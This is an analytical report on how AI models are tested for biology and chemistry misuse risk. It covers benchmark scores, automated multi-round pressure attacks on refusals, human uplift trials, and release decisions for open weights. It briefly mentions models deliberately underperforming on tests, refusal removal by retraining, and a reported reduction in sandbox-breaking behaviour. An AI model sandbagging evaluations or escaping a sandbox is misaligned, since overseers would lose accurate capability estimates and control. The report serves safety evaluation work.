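Beam's results show that a model can rank high on question-based tests and low on practical tasks. It came first of 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and tied for third on VCT, both sets of select-all questions, but came eleventh on both design tasks. One task was to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. The other was to disguise a sequence from screening software while keeping a way to recover the original.

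Neither ranking is very precise. The top five models on the pathogen test were within one percentage point of each other, and each design task used only ten sequences. In the task of dividing DNA, Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts and solved every sequence at least once, so it could do the task but not reliably. In the screening task, its average score was 27.9%, but the average of its best attempt at each sequence was 51.6%. A user who can try several times and recognise a good result might therefore do better than the model's average score.

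Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar gap. Their retrained gpt-oss did well on the multiple-choice questions and on those that needed long, open-ended answers, but it fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though they had made extra training data for that skill.

A model that could help may still refuse. *FUSE* (Jin and colleagues, September 2026) compares 12 commercial models on both knowledge and refusal in chemistry and biology. The researchers estimated knowledge from four-option questions. To measure refusal, they had an automated attacker hold a five-round conversation with each model in 298 scenarios, pressing harder as it went, and another model scored the result from 0 to 100. To measure severity, they asked 200 open questions and scored how usable the harmful content was in the replies where the model complied.

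| Pair of measures | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and refusal under pressure | 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.47 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Refusal under pressure and severity | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.78 |

With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant, and none of these does. Their intervals range from near-zero or negative correlations to strong ones, so Jin and colleagues avoid calling the three measures independent. Individual pairs of models are better evidence for measuring them separately than the correlations are. For example, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly identical knowledge estimates but refusal scores of 89.9 and 60.2.

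The refusal scores measure the service customers use, which can include filters outside the model. Three Claude models returned blank replies in 68% to 79% of the conversation turns, probably because such a filter had blocked the output, and Jin and colleagues counted each blank as a successful refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.6 this way. Its score would fall to 28.8 if every scenario with only blank replies counted as zero, though it scored 98.8 in the few scenarios where it always answered. An outside filter gives no protection once someone can download the weights, so a score that depends on one can't reassure a developer of an open-weight model.

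Severity is even harder to measure. The 12 models' average scores all fell between 69 and 78. The grading model scored replies 18 points higher than three human experts scored the same replies, but ranked them in roughly the same order. Its scores can help rank models, but they can't justify an absolute threshold.

### Whether the help improves what people do

Testing the claim about uplift requires an experiment with people. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use mid-2025 language models while the rest had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

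Those rates are about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to 7 points in favour of the models, which just includes a doubling of the completion rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues also analysed the separate tasks together and estimated that using the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Small effects on single tasks can compound into large ones over a whole project. If a project needed three such tasks and the effects were independent, a factor of 1.4 on each would multiply the chance of finishing by 2.7. A factor of 0.74 would multiply it by 0.4, and a factor of 2.62 would multiply it by 18. The trial's results are therefore compatible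 with the models either hindering novices or helping them a lot.

The trial compared people who had models with people who didn't, so it can't show whether a model with a higher score helps more. The estimated gain of 1.4 therefore doesn't confirm the tests, but the trial doesn't prove that high scores are meaningless either. A model may contain the knowledge tested, as its score suggests, and still fail to help because novices don't know what to ask, can't tell good advice from bad or lack skill with their hands. An experiment could test whether higher-scoring models help more by giving different groups models with clearly different scores and keeping other conditions equal.

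Reflection AI's 20-person trial came closer to this. Kimi K3 was about 10 points ahead of Beam on two of the four sets of biology questions, although the models scored nearly the same on VCT and the pathogen test. Ten people used each model to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The median mark was zero in both groups. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because no group worked without a model and the groups were small. If one person in ten scores above zero, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

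A trial that Anthropic ran with Claude Mythos Preview found clearer gains. According to *Section 2*, participants in the control group earned on average 27% of the available marks for a virology task, while those using an agent version of the model earned 68%. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also scored higher on VCT, 57.4% to 48.3%, but two models are too few to establish that higher test scores go with better human performance. The models are also newer than those in Hong and colleagues' trial and the tasks differ, so the clearer gains could be due to better models or to a task that was easier to help with.

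There is less evidence on the final claim, that better performance leads to harm. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, time and the intention to hurt people, and no test of a model measures those. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Hong and colleagues and Reflection AI both studied novices instead. An expert may need only one missing piece of information, so a trial that finds no benefit for novices is weak evidence about experts.

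### Comparing a model with those already available

Meta and Reflection AI avoid most of these difficulties by asking only whether the new model adds anything to what people can already download. If it doesn't, releasing it should change little, even if nobody knows how dangerous the existing models are. This marginal-risk argument suits multiple-choice tests better than an absolute threshold does, because some faults in a test affect the new and existing models similarly.

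If a badly chosen scoring rule or an unfamiliar prompt lowers one model's score more than its rivals' scores, that model will look safer by comparison. Wallace and colleagues' comparison probably errs in the other direction. They retrained gpt-oss to bring out its abilities but lacked the resources to do the same for DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models, so they probably exaggerated its lead. This is the safer error because it overstates the risk of releasing gpt-oss. They concluded that its release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was already available.

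Beam's chemistry score supports Reflection AI's claim about chemistry, since it is well below that of GLM-5.3, the strongest model on that test. The claim is harder to support on the pathogen test, where Beam had the highest score of all 13 models, 61% against GLM-5.2's 60.7%. A lead of 0.3 points on 100 questions neither shows nor rules out a real advantage.

A larger problem builds up over several releases. Suppose each new open model scores 3 points above the previous best. A 408-question test can't reliably confirm a gap that small, so each developer can argue that its model adds nothing material. After five releases, the best open model is 15 points above the original baseline, yet no developer has reported a significant increase. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. A practical remedy is to report each model's distance from a fixed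 baseline, such as the best open model on a given date, as well as from the latest rival.

### Why scores near the ceiling stop separating models

Jin and colleagues also tested three models on 75 public cybersecurity questions. The weakest model missed one question, and scores ranged from 98.7% to 100%, so the test could not show how the models differed. When the same models faced pressure to help with attacks, their refusal scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2.

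Item response theory shows how quickly a test score becomes less sensitive to ability as it nears 100%. On four-option questions of equal difficulty, raising a model's ability by two units lifts its expected score from 62.5% to 91.1% if its ability starts equal to the questions' difficulty, but only from 96.4% to 99.5% if it starts three units higher. On a 100-question test, chance alone could easily produce a 3-point gap, and errors in the answer key narrow the range of high scores further.

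Saturation especially weakens the marginal-risk argument. Once the best open models score 98% on a test, every later model will seem to add nothing, however much more it knows. Anyone who relies on that argument needs a test on which the best open models still get many questions wrong.

An expert baseline can stop being useful long before scores reach 100%. In Reflection AI's comparison, all 13 models beat the 31% expert baseline on the pathogen test, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. The test could still separate a weak model from a strong one, but beating the expert baseline no longer distinguishes one of these models from another.

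Developers replace tests that have become saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's standard tests of safe behaviour had become relatively saturated, so it built new ones from conversations that its existing models handled badly. The same approach can work for knowledge tests, but questions chosen because one model fails them will make that model look worse than its rivals.

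### Screening models and clearing them

A multiple-choice test is most useful as an early screen. It costs little enough to run on every version of a model during training, and the results can show a developer months before release that fuller tests will be necessary. Even fairly harmless questions can serve this purpose. Only 304 of Jin and colleagues' 3,773 questions concerned specific hazards, but the 12 models ranked in nearly the same order on those 304 as on the full set (a correlation of 0.93). This makes screening easier because evaluators can avoid the most sensitive material. It also suggests that such a test largely measures general scientific ability.

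A screen saves more work when it excludes more models from fuller testing. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a dangerous capability, and a screen sends 9 of them on to fuller testing, along with 30 of the other 90. Evaluators then have to examine 39 models closely instead of 100. But if all current models score above the threshold, all 100 go on to fuller testing and the screen saves no work. WMDP is close to this situation, since all the open models in Reflection AI's comparison scored at least 58.6% on it.

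In the same example, one of the 61 models below the threshold has the capability. A developer that cleared all 61 on their scores alone would release that model without detecting the capability. This mistake might be tolerable if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can add a filter or withdraw access. It is much harder to accept if the weights are public, because the developer can't recall them.

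A low score may reflect refusal or deliberate underperformance instead of missing knowledge. Users can also add to what a model knows. Web browsing and the removal of refusals accounted for most of the improvement in OpenAI's retrained biology model. Meta did not test retraining for Code World Model because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption seems too optimistic for an open-weight release, since one expert can retrain the model and share it with everyone else.

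Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 shows a more careful way to use uncertain evidence. After testing the model with knowledge questions, laboratory-planning tasks, expert attacks and trials with people, Anthropic could not rule out that it had reached the capability level that called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic released the model with those safeguards without first proving that it had the capability. Under this rule, missing or ambiguous evidence leads to more protection. A developer who instead requires proof of danger before adding safeguards could release a dangerous model without them because a badly designed test missed the capability.

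### A worked decision for a score of 70%

The same 70% would mean different things on different tests:

| Test | What 70% would mean |
|---|---|
| WMDP chemistry | Within the range of current open models (58.6% to 78.2%) |
| OpenAI's Tacit Knowledge test | Below the experts' consensus of 80%, perhaps above most single experts |
| VCT | About three times the average expert, and above every model listed earlier |
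| The 75 cybersecurity questions in *FUSE* | Far below all three models tested |

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model that got 286 of WMDP's 408 chemistry questions right, or 70.1%. The model refused none of them, and its answers hardly changed when the options were reordered. All results for this model are invented.

The developer can't claim that the model lacks the knowledge, because the score, corrected for guessing, implies that the model knows about 60% of the answers. If the developer set 50% as the score that triggers fuller testing, the model is well above it.

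The developer might still claim that the new model has no more knowledge than existing ones. It runs GLM-5.3 with the same prompt and letter scoring, and GLM-5.3 answers 319 questions correctly (78.2%). That is 8.1 points higher than the new model's score, with an interval of 2.1 to 14.1, so the new model has less knowledge by this measure.

Letter scoring gives neither model a chance to reason, so the developer repeats the test with written answers. The new model now gets 331 right (81.1%) and GLM-5.3 gets 339 (83.1%). The gap shrinks to 2.0 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 7.2. The developer can say that the models have similar scores, but not that the new one is behind. Users will let the model reason, so this comparison should count for more than the letter-scored one.

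Next, the developer trains copies of both models to stop refusing and gives them 60 practical chemistry problems with open answers, which experts mark without knowing which model wrote them. The new model solves 33 and GLM-5.3 solves 24, a lead of 15 percentage points with an interval from −3 to 33. The new model could therefore be anywhere from no better to much better. These problems are closer to what an attacker would need than the multiple-choice questions are.

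| Result of the practical test | Decision about the weights |
|---|---|
| Clearly no better than GLM-5.3 | Publish, if the other tests agree and the absolute risk is acceptable |
| Too uncertain to tell | Wait and test more |
| Clearly better than GLM-5.3 | Don't publish; consider access through the developer's own servers |

The developer should wait. If the true lead is 15 points, about 170 problems would give an 80% chance of detecting it, so the developer needs roughly 110 more. It should also decide how large a lead it would accept before seeing the new results, because otherwise it could call almost any result "comparable".

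In the meantime, the developer could offer the model through its own servers, provided its safeguards would be strong enough even if the capability were real. Anthropic follows this principle by releasing its strongest models in two forms. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the general version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, while organisations can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos 5.2. The developer in this example could likewise block hazardous chemistry requests and remove the block later if the larger test finds no advantage, but it could not add a block to weights it had already published.
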